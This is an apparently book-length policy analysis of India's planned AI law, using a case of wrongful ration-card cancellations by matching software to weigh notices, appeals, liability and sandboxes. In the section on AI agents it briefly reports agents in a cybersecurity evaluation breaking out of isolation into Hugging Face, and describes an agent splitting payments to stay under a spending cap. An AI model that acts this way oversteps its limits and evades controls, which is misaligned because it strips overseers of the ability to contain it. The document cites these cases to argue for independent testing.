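Suppose that an AI Act required notice, reasons and a review, and that a state built these duties into its ration register. A case like Bee's might then go as follows:

1. The matching software flags a household because it has linked the husband to a car. The register refuses to accept a cancellation unless the request names the record, the database it came from and the official responsible.
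2. The register sends a notice by text message and prints a copy at the family's ration shop, in a language the family reads. The notice gives the name on the vehicle registration and explains that software made the link. The rations continue.
3. The register logs the notice and its stated reason. A copy goes to the regulator at once, so that the department cannot quietly change the reason later.
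4. The family appeals in one step, by replying to the message, calling a free number or telling the shopkeeper. It does not have to prove anything at this point.
5. A second official compares the records and has fifteen days to confirm or reject the match. If the deadline passes, the card stays valid.
6. The regulator sees how many cancellations each district proposes and how many officials reverse. If one district reverses half of its cases, the regulator can order it to stop using the software until somebody finds the fault.

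With the log, officials would also have had to send Bee a new notice when they changed their reason for refusing her, and she could then have started a new appeal.

Appeals help only the people who make them. In the earlier invented example, the software flagged 475,000 ineligible households and 95,000 eligible ones. Suppose that 60 per cent of the eligible households appeal, and that 10 per cent of the ineligible ones also appeal, hoping to be wrongly cleared.

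| Illustrative figures | Officials check only appeals | Officials check every flag |
|---|---|---|
| Cases to check | 104,500 | 570,000 |
| Working days for 1,000 inspectors at ten visits a day | About 10 | 57 |
| Eligible households that still lose their cards | 38,000 | None, if the checks are accurate |

Checking only the appeals saves more than four-fifths of the work, but about 120,000 people lose their food because nobody in their household replied. Some would have changed their phone number, some would have been unable to read the message, and others would have assumed that arguing with the government was pointless. A state should not treat silence as agreement. It could decide the appeals first and then visit the households that had not answered, starting with those matched on only a name and address.

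None of this requires advanced AI or a new national database. Most of it is a form that an official cannot skip.

### The October 2026 handbook on training data

The government's own techno-legal work has concentrated on an earlier stage, the training of AI systems. On 30 October 2026 IT Secretary Krishnan launched a handbook on the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for AI training. MeitY prepared it with the iSPIRT Foundation, whose co-founder had sat on the guidelines committee. The handbook sets out a draft framework for letting companies and researchers train models on data from hospitals, banks and public agencies without those institutions handing over the raw records.

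Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026) describes a framework with four technical parts: a data exchange platform, computer-readable electronic contracts, a secure computing environment, and differential privacy. According to Business Standard's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026), Sood summarised the approach as moving the model to the data rather than the data to the model. The framework also records where data came from, what permissions apply to it and how developers used it.

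Differential privacy adds carefully measured random noise so that the result of a calculation barely depends on any one person. In its standard form, for any possible result,

probability with your record ≤ e^ε × probability without it

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. If ε is 0.1, including your record can make a result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. A smaller ε protects people better but makes the data less useful, so somebody has to choose the balance.

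The handbook has a sensible purpose. Its drafters argue that removing names and identity numbers is not enough to anonymise data, because others can often still work out who the people are, and that small companies lose out when only large ones have data. They suggest that the framework could add $500 billion in value to the economy by 2030, though this is a potential figure that depends on data holders agreeing to take part. Abrar (2026) reports in *India's DEPA Framework* that the first pilots will be in finance and healthcare.

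DEPA for training would not have helped Bee, since it governs how developers build a model, not how officials use its output. Its differential privacy hides each individual's record, whereas Bee needed a notice showing exactly which record the state had used. Its electronic contracts and data tracing are more useful precedents. If MeitY can design software that records every permitted use of a hospital's data during training, it can design a ration register that records why an official cancelled a card.

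### When the infrastructure shuts people out

Aadhaar failures have kept people from getting food. Fingerprints wear down with age and manual work, rural networks fail, and an Aadhaar number may be missing from the ration list or attached to the wrong person. The finance ministry's *Economic Survey* for 2016-17 cited authentication failure rates of 49 per cent in Jharkhand, 37 per cent in Rajasthan and 6 per cent in Gujarat. In 2018 the agency that runs Aadhaar told the Supreme Court that about 12 per cent of authentications for government services failed. These rates count failed attempts, and many people succeed on another try, so the share who went without food was lower.

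The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar measured the loss directly in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020). In an experiment covering 15 million people, they worked with the state of Jharkhand to randomly choose which areas would first require biometric checks at ration shops. The checks alone did not reduce the theft of grain. The average family spent slightly more time and money collecting its grain, and people who had not previously registered an Aadhaar number received 10 per cent less. When the state later used the shops' transaction records to decide how much grain to send them, theft fell a great deal, but genuine recipients also received less.

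This is strong evidence against making Aadhaar the only means of access. A family that lost its rations because of a failed fingerprint scan could hardly appeal through another scan. The objection is much weaker against notices and logs, because people don't have to prove their identity to learn what the state has done. Any step that needs identification should have an offline alternative, such as a paper card and a signature in the shop's register.

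The Act should also settle what happens when the technology fails. Lahoti asked telecom companies to consider whether services could continue if an AI-dependent function stopped working. If the system failed at a ration shop, the shop would hand over the grain and sort out the record afterwards. When the Supreme Court upheld the use of Aadhaar for welfare in 2018, it recorded the government's assurance that nobody who deserved a benefit would lose it because authentication failed. An AI Act could make that assurance a legal duty, with a penalty for breaching it.

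### Who checks the code, and who checks the state

The techno-legal approach relies heavily on the people who write and run the software. A department could report that its register had sent every notice, and outsiders could not easily check. Amnesty International's failed attempt to test EntityMatch shows how completely a state and its supplier can keep outsiders away. Digital signatures are used to prove who made an entry and that nobody has altered it, but someone with a stolen key may be able to sign a false entry that looks genuine. In October 2026, Business Standard reported eight compromised keys at eMudhra, a company that issues digital certificates.

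The notices provide a partial check on the log because people outside the department hold them. If a family has a notice that is not in the log, or the log shows a notice that the family never received, something has gone wrong. The regulator could phone a few hundred households chosen at random from the cancellation list and ask what they received, without needing access to the source code.

The regulator should also be able to test the matching software by submitting invented households, including pairs of men with similar names, and seeing which ones the system links. The Act would have to require both the department and the supplier to allow these tests, and forbid contracts that prevent them.

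The hardest objection to answer is that the state would still be regulating itself. MeitY would design the infrastructure, the central government would appoint the regulator, and another department would run the welfare scheme. The present arrangements are not encouraging, since Vaishnaw chairs the AI group while also heading the railways ministry, which runs a huge public service and could become a large user of AI.

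Regulators and judges are all part of the state in some sense, but governments do sometimes lose in court. The Bombay High Court struck down MeitY's fact-check rule, and the Supreme Court made Telangana check its cancelled ration cards. Whether a regulator is part of the state matters less than whether the same people can control the system, the evidence and the decision on a complaint. A state department can run the ration register if the regulator holds its own copy of the log and can order corrections, and if a family can go to court when the regulator does nothing.

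Ministers could still weaken the regulator through its budget. The Data Protection Board, for example, gets its money through a ministry that it may one day have to investigate. Parliament could instead charge an AI authority's costs to the Consolidated Fund of India, as the Constitution does for the national auditor. The government would then need an amending Act to remove that protection, and could not simply cut the authority's funding in MeitY's budget.

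## What the ministry and others proposed in 2026

By early December 2026 the Indian government had published neither a draft of its AI law nor the consultation paper that Vaishnaw had promised would come first. MeitY's plans are known mostly from press reports and remarks by Vaishnaw and Krishnan. Nearly all of these plans concern companies. Some proposals from outside the ministry address different harms, and a few would also bind the state.

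### How the proposals emerged

Parliament and officials were already discussing a law before Vaishnaw's June interview. On 30 March the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology presented a report on AI that examined its impact on individual ministries and agencies (Lok Sabha Secretariat, 2026). According to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026), the committee recommended that the government explore a comprehensive law to prevent the misuse of AI. "Misuse" could include a food department cancelling ration cards solely on the basis of a computer's output, but most people would think first of a fraudster cloning a voice.

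*Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reports that the new AI Governance and Economic Group was preparing in April to argue for a single legal framework for AI companies, including chatbot developers. EnterpriseAM's *India draws up a unified AI regulatory framework* adds that the framework would include testing sandboxes and clarify who is accountable for what AI systems do.

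The Indian Express published the most detailed account on 22 July. Vision IAS (2026) and Ease My Prep (2026) each summarised it for civil service candidates under the title *Centre weighs curbs on AI autonomy, consent rules for deepfakes*. According to these summaries, MeitY was considering a separate AI law, consent for synthetic media, limits on AI agents, new liability rules and sandboxes for high-risk uses.

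These ideas were under study, and the government was more cautious in Parliament. In a written reply a week later, Prasada promised only that any new measures, "if considered necessary", would follow the usual legislative procedures, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026).

### A law separate from the IT Act

MeitY has asked its cyber laws division to look for gaps in the IT Act and its rules. A separate Act could apply to welfare decisions, which rules made under the IT Act cannot easily cover.

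The ministry has not explained how a new Act would fit with the February 2026 rules on synthetic media. Suppose a company uses a teacher's face in a correctly labelled AI-generated advertisement. The advertisement might comply with the February rules but break a new law requiring her consent, and the platform would need to know whether it could leave the advertisement up. Anantam IAS's *India's Emerging AI Law*, an explainer from a coaching company for civil service candidates, warns that another broad statute could add to overlap and uncertainty. A clause stating which law prevails would remove much of this risk.

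According to Ojha's (2026) Hindi article *AI पर सख्त नियमों की तैयारी!* ("Strict rules on AI in preparation!"), the law may also set a broad risk framework for companies that launch new AI services in India. If the final text kept that wording, the framework would not cover Samagra Vedika, both because the system dates from 2016 and because a state government runs it.

### Consent for the use of a person's likeness

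MeitY is considering a consent-based framework for synthetic media, because a label tells viewers that a video is synthetic but gives the person in it no say over its use. It has also proposed that labels stay visible for a video's full length, according to The Pioneer.

Anantam IAS suggests requiring separate permission to record a face or voice, clone it, train a model on it, generate new material and distribute the result. Consent would cover only a stated purpose, and the person could withdraw it. If a singer let a company clone her voice for a soap advertisement, for example, the company could not reuse the clone in a political message.

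Indian courts already order platforms to remove some deepfakes. Nadkarni notes that the courts rely on existing protections for reputation, dignity and personality. A consent rule could make such cases easier to win, because the singer would not have to show that the message damaged her reputation, and the company would have to show that it had her permission.

The proposal leaves several difficult questions open:

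- Withdrawal. A company can delete an advertisement, but it cannot easily remove one voice from a model trained on thousands. The law would have to say whether withdrawal applies to the model or only to new recordings.
- Public photographs. The data protection Act does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves. A photograph on an open profile is ideal material for a deepfake, so a consent law would have to cover it explicitly.
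- Satire and news. Without an exception, a politician could block an AI-generated parody by refusing permission.
- Anonymous offenders. Fraudsters will not ask for consent, and a victim who can't identify them can't sue them.

The rule would therefore work best against advertisers, studios and other businesses that victims can find. India would still rely on platforms to take down anonymous deepfakes.

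### Limits on AI agents

The government is also considering how much AI agents may do without human approval and whether they may keep and reuse data. Vision IAS reports that India is studying Singapore's framework for agents as a possible model. That framework is voluntary, so India would have to add its own penalties to make any limits binding.

Regulators would need some way to measure autonomy. Anantam IAS says an agent's risk depends on its permissions, how long it runs and which systems it can reach, as well as the size of the underlying model. It recommends spending caps, short-lived passwords, logs of each action, a way to reverse mistakes and an effective stop control.

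An agent allowed to spend up to 5,000 rupees per transaction without approval could split a 60,000-rupee purchase into twelve payments and stay within the limit. A daily cap of 5,000 rupees would prevent this, but it would also stop a small shop's agent from ordering a normal delivery.

Data retention involves a similar trade-off. An agent that remembers a customer's preferences is more useful, but one that handled a medical insurance claim might later reuse the details in a job application. From May 2027, the data protection Act will generally require companies that rely on consent to use personal data only for the purpose the person agreed to, so MeitY would need to explain what a separate rule for agents adds.

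Anantam IAS would require human approval for irreversible actions, including denying a benefit or changing a public record. This requirement would protect a family like Bismillah Bee's only if the law applied to the state and required the person giving approval to check the underlying records.

Legal limits also depend on agents staying within their permissions. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposedly isolated for a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported in September that recent incidents had revived debate over whether India needed binding oversight and independent testing. Without testing, a regulator would have to rely on a company's own assurance that its agents obeyed the limits.

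### Who pays when AI causes harm

According to Outlook Business, the government is examining whether AI companies should have the same safe harbour as social media platforms. One difficulty is that a chatbot's answers are hard to trace to a source. MeitY has asked two private-sector legal experts to submit draft liability frameworks.

Prasada's July reply was to a question about whether the government would issue separate guidelines for systems that help people reach other people's content and systems that generate content themselves. The distinction is useful and an AI Act could adopt it, but many products do both. For example, a search engine may show an AI-written summary above a list of links, and the law would have to treat the two parts differently.

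Losing safe harbour does not automatically make a company liable, because the injured person still needs a legal ground for the claim. According to an article published by Chambers, established doctrines rely on foreseeability, intent and proximate causation (a sufficiently direct link between an act and the harm). AI agents make all three harder to prove.

Imagine that a clinic's booking agent sends a patient's medical file to a stranger. The clinic blames the company that built the agent, which blames the developer of the underlying model, which says the clinic gave the agent too much access. India could choose between several liability rules:

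| Rule | What the patient would have to prove | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A company was careless, and its carelessness caused the harm | The companies hold most of the evidence |
| Presumed fault | The system caused the harm; the company must then show that it took proper care | Small companies may struggle to keep the necessary records |
| Strict liability | The system caused the harm | Careful companies pay as well as careless ones |

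Anantam IAS wants liability to depend on each party's control, knowledge, duty and contribution to the harm. That is a fair way to divide the cost among the companies, but the patient should not have to work out each company's share. The law could let her claim the full amount from any company that was partly responsible, and that company could then recover the other companies' shares from them.

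Clear liability rules could also reduce the ministry's informal power over platforms, because a company that knew its legal duties in advance would have less reason to seek the ministry's approval. This summer the ministry sent notices about WhatsApp's username feature, citing impersonation and scams. Nadkarni reports that the notices raised questions about whether safe harbour had in effect become a way of approving products before launch.

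### Regulatory sandboxes

A sandbox trial with real users usually works as follows:

1. A company describes the product, the risks it wants to test and any rule it wants the regulator to relax.
2. The regulator limits the number of users and the length of the trial, and sets safeguards.
3. The company runs the trial and reports the results.
4. The regulator decides whether the product can launch more widely and whether the rule needs to change.

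The Reserve Bank and SEBI already run sandboxes. MeitY plans to consult both about sandboxes for high-risk AI, particularly in finance and public services.

Finance is the easier case, because customers can usually choose whether to join a trial and an experienced regulator supervises it. A family that depends on rations has neither that choice nor such a regulator. Anantam IAS recommends telling participants about the trial, letting them opt out easily, compensating them for harm, and keeping privacy, consumer and anti-discrimination duties in force throughout.

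A well-designed sandbox could still be valuable in welfare. A trial on 20,000 households, using the same invented error rates as the earlier Telangana example, would include 1,000 ineligible households and 19,000 eligible ones. The software would correctly flag 950 of the ineligible households and wrongly flag 190 of the eligible ones. Ten inspectors each making ten visits a day could check all 1,140 in about 12 working days. If every family kept its rations during the trial, the state would learn how often the software was wrong before anyone went hungry because of it.

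For a sandbox to work, somebody would need the power to stop the system from expanding after a bad result. The July reports do not specify who would have that power. If the department that wants the savings also runs the trial and judges the results, the sandbox could become little more than the first stage of the launch.

### The delayed consultation paper

On 8 October, at the launch of the World Bank's World Development Report 2026, Vaishnaw promised the consultation paper. According to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026), he said the paper would be the basis for India's AI regulations.

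He named safety as the most important theme and called deepfakes a "nuisance" that could cause huge problems in society, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). The consultation paper would also cover training workers in new skills and making sure AI left nobody behind. The New Indian Express's *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) also mentions harm to users and a "human-first approach", and Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* mentions psychological risks.

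The emphasis on deepfakes is a little surprising, because Krishnan had said in July that existing law had so far been adequate for the initial concerns about them, and India had introduced detailed rules on synthetic media as recently as February. Provisions on consent and liability would still add to those rules. Skills training mainly needs money and teachers, which the government can provide without an AI Act.

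Vaishnaw also said, "A bulk of these regulations will have to be undertaken by the industry." He could mean that companies would do most of the work of complying with binding rules, or that they would write and enforce many of the rules themselves. IANS reports the remark as giving industry primary responsibility for tackling the risks. Either approach would do little for someone harmed by a government department.

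Vaishnaw spoke in favour of a law on 23 October at the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi. EconoTimes reported that the government still planned to seek the views of citizens and industry in the following weeks. On 8 October he had promised a paper within 30 days, but none had appeared by 7 November.

Hindustan Times reported on 6 December that MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models. It linked the delay to global concerns about AI and encryption, the mathematical scrambling that protects private messages and bank transfers. If AI makes encryption easier to break, officials have good reason to reconsider the paper's sections on advanced models.

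It is a weaker reason for holding back the rest. The latest model does not affect whether a company needs permission to clone someone's voice, or the choice between negligence and strict liability. MeitY could publish those questions now and cover advanced models in a second paper. The models will probably keep changing, so waiting for them to settle could delay the whole law indefinitely.

After publication, the government would still have to consider comments, draft a Bill and get it through both houses of Parliament.

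### Other designs

Some authors would centre the law on the safety of advanced AI. Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026), published twelve days before Pattanaik's op-ed, argues that Indian legislation has three "critical levers" it can use immediately. It calls for India to shape AI safety to benefit the country and set an example for other emerging economies. Its themes include digital public infrastructure, financial inclusion and data governance, which overlap with Pattanaik's interest in building on India's existing systems.

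A law focused on advanced models would need technical testers with a right to examine those models before and after release. It could prevent harms that no individual lawsuit could repair, such as an agent disabling a payment network. But a system like Samagra Vedika would probably be too simple to qualify for testing.

Other proposals start with protecting workers. BasisPoint Insight's *India's AI Reckoning* argues that comprehensive legislation is overdue but that India needs more than rules imported from Europe or East Asia. It calls for a law that protects Indian workers and the country's technological future, and that makes AI serve national development as well as the companies that deploy it.

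Such a law could work well for automated management. It could require a delivery company to explain why software suspended a driver, as Uruguay's labour law for platforms already does. It would be less effective against job losses, because a company that uses AI to hire fewer graduates has not made a decision about any particular person. Vaishnaw's emphasis on skills responds to job losses, but retraining does not give a suspended driver a way to appeal.

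SCC Online cites India's communal diversity and warns that people could exploit an unregulated space to cause unrest. It also calls the existing rules "unnecessarily convoluted". This criticism supports a separate Act, although a new law could become just as convoluted if MeitY kept all the old rules alongside it.

Three members of Parliament have introduced or listed Bills on children's safety online. According to Nadkarni, Baijayant Panda's Bill would require parental authorisation for children under 13 to open social media or gaming accounts, and Manish Tewari's would require platforms to design their services to reduce risks to children. Kartikeya Sharma's would set protective defaults for young users and restrict their access to social media at night. Nadkarni does not expect Parliament to take up any of them, but the duty to anticipate harm in Tewari's Bill could be useful in an AI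 Act, especially for chatbots that children use.

Industry has generally preferred to work with existing law. On 30 October the Data Security Council of India, an industry body, released a liability guide for AI agents. Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a discussion paper, open for feedback, on how current legal doctrines apply when agents from several suppliers act independently. The guide could help companies before Parliament passes any new law, and experience with it could show which gaps need legislation.

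The case for light rules is reasonable. A start-up with ten employees can't comply with requirements that suit a multinational, and a bad definition in an Act could remain in force for years. But the guide is for companies deciding how to share responsibility in their contracts. People outside those contracts would still have to prove their case under existing law, and they would gain no new rights if companies understood that law better.

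### How the designs compare

The table compares the main designs with Pattanaik's. Supporters of a law on advanced models or a law on workers have not agreed on a single text, so those rows describe what each law would most naturally contain.

| Design | Whom it binds | Which harms come first | How it grades risk | Who enforces it | What an injured person gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattanaik | The state and business | Wrong decisions about people, such as a lost ration card | By use, as in the EU | Not settled; it would build on public digital infrastructure | By implication, an explanation and a second look |
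| MeitY's ideas, July to October | AI companies and platforms | Deepfakes and unsafe AI | A broad risk framework; sandboxes for high-risk uses | Not settled; industry would have a large role | Possibly a claim over the use of their likeness; liability rules undecided |
| Testing of advanced models | Developers of the most capable models | Accidents and attacks involving AI agents | By what a model can do | Independent testers with a regulator behind them | Little directly, because the aim is prevention |
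| Worker protection | Employers and companies that deploy AI | Unfair automated management and job losses | By the effect on workers | Labour authorities | An explanation and a chance to challenge the decision |
| Existing law, as in the industry guide | Companies, under their present duties | Mistakes by AI agents | No fixed classes; courts look at each case | Courts and current regulators | Compensation, if they can prove their claim |
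| Anantam IAS | Companies and public authorities | Deepfakes and irreversible actions by agents | By rights, safety, scale, reversibility and vulnerability | Sector regulators that coordinate with MeitY | Notice, explanation, correction and human review |

The designs are partly compatible. An Act could require consent for voice cloning and also give people a review when software stops their benefits, since the rules apply to different situations. Their priorities are harder to reconcile. A new regulator with fifty employees could not test every advanced model, investigate every deepfake and inspect the welfare software of every state, so Parliament would have to say which duties came first.

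Pattanaik and Anantam IAS agree most closely on the state's obligations. Anantam IAS writes that a public authority cannot pass its accountability to a supplier and must remain answerable for legality, discrimination, reasons and appeals.

### Whether any official proposal binds the state

None of the government's publicly reported proposals would give a department new legal duties to the people affected by its AI systems. The consultation paper might include such duties, but Vaishnaw did not list them among its themes.

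The nearest official idea concerns government purchasing. Vaishnaw said on 8 October that the government would draw up a list of approved companies, and that only they could bid for central and state departments' AI projects. He presented this as a way to ensure that departments used AI safely and within defined limits.

Checking suppliers would help exclude incompetent or insecure ones. It would not have prevented the mistake in Bee's case, because a competent supplier can sell matching software to a department that sets the threshold too low or never checks the results. The list would also not cover systems that departments build themselves, and might not affect existing contracts.

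The government could make the list more useful by admitting only companies that accept independent tests, report error rates and design their software to identify the record behind each decision. Departments would then have the information to explain a refusal. But they would have no new duty to give it to the family, and the family could not enforce the department's contract with its supplier.

Another purchasing proposal followed in November. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported that the government might ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems. This could make India less dependent on foreign companies, but it would not make it easier for people to get back a ration card that an AI model had cancelled.

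Sandboxes for public services come closer to regulating a department's own conduct, because the regulator could impose conditions on the trial. But those conditions would normally end with the trial, and the Samagra Vedika system has been running for ten years.

MeitY could bind the state without abandoning its other ideas. A Bill that puts duties on anyone who "deploys" an AI system could cover government departments through its definition of a person, as the data protection Act does. When the consultation paper appears, it would be useful for people who want the law to protect families like Bee's to check that definition first, then any power to exempt government bodies from the law.
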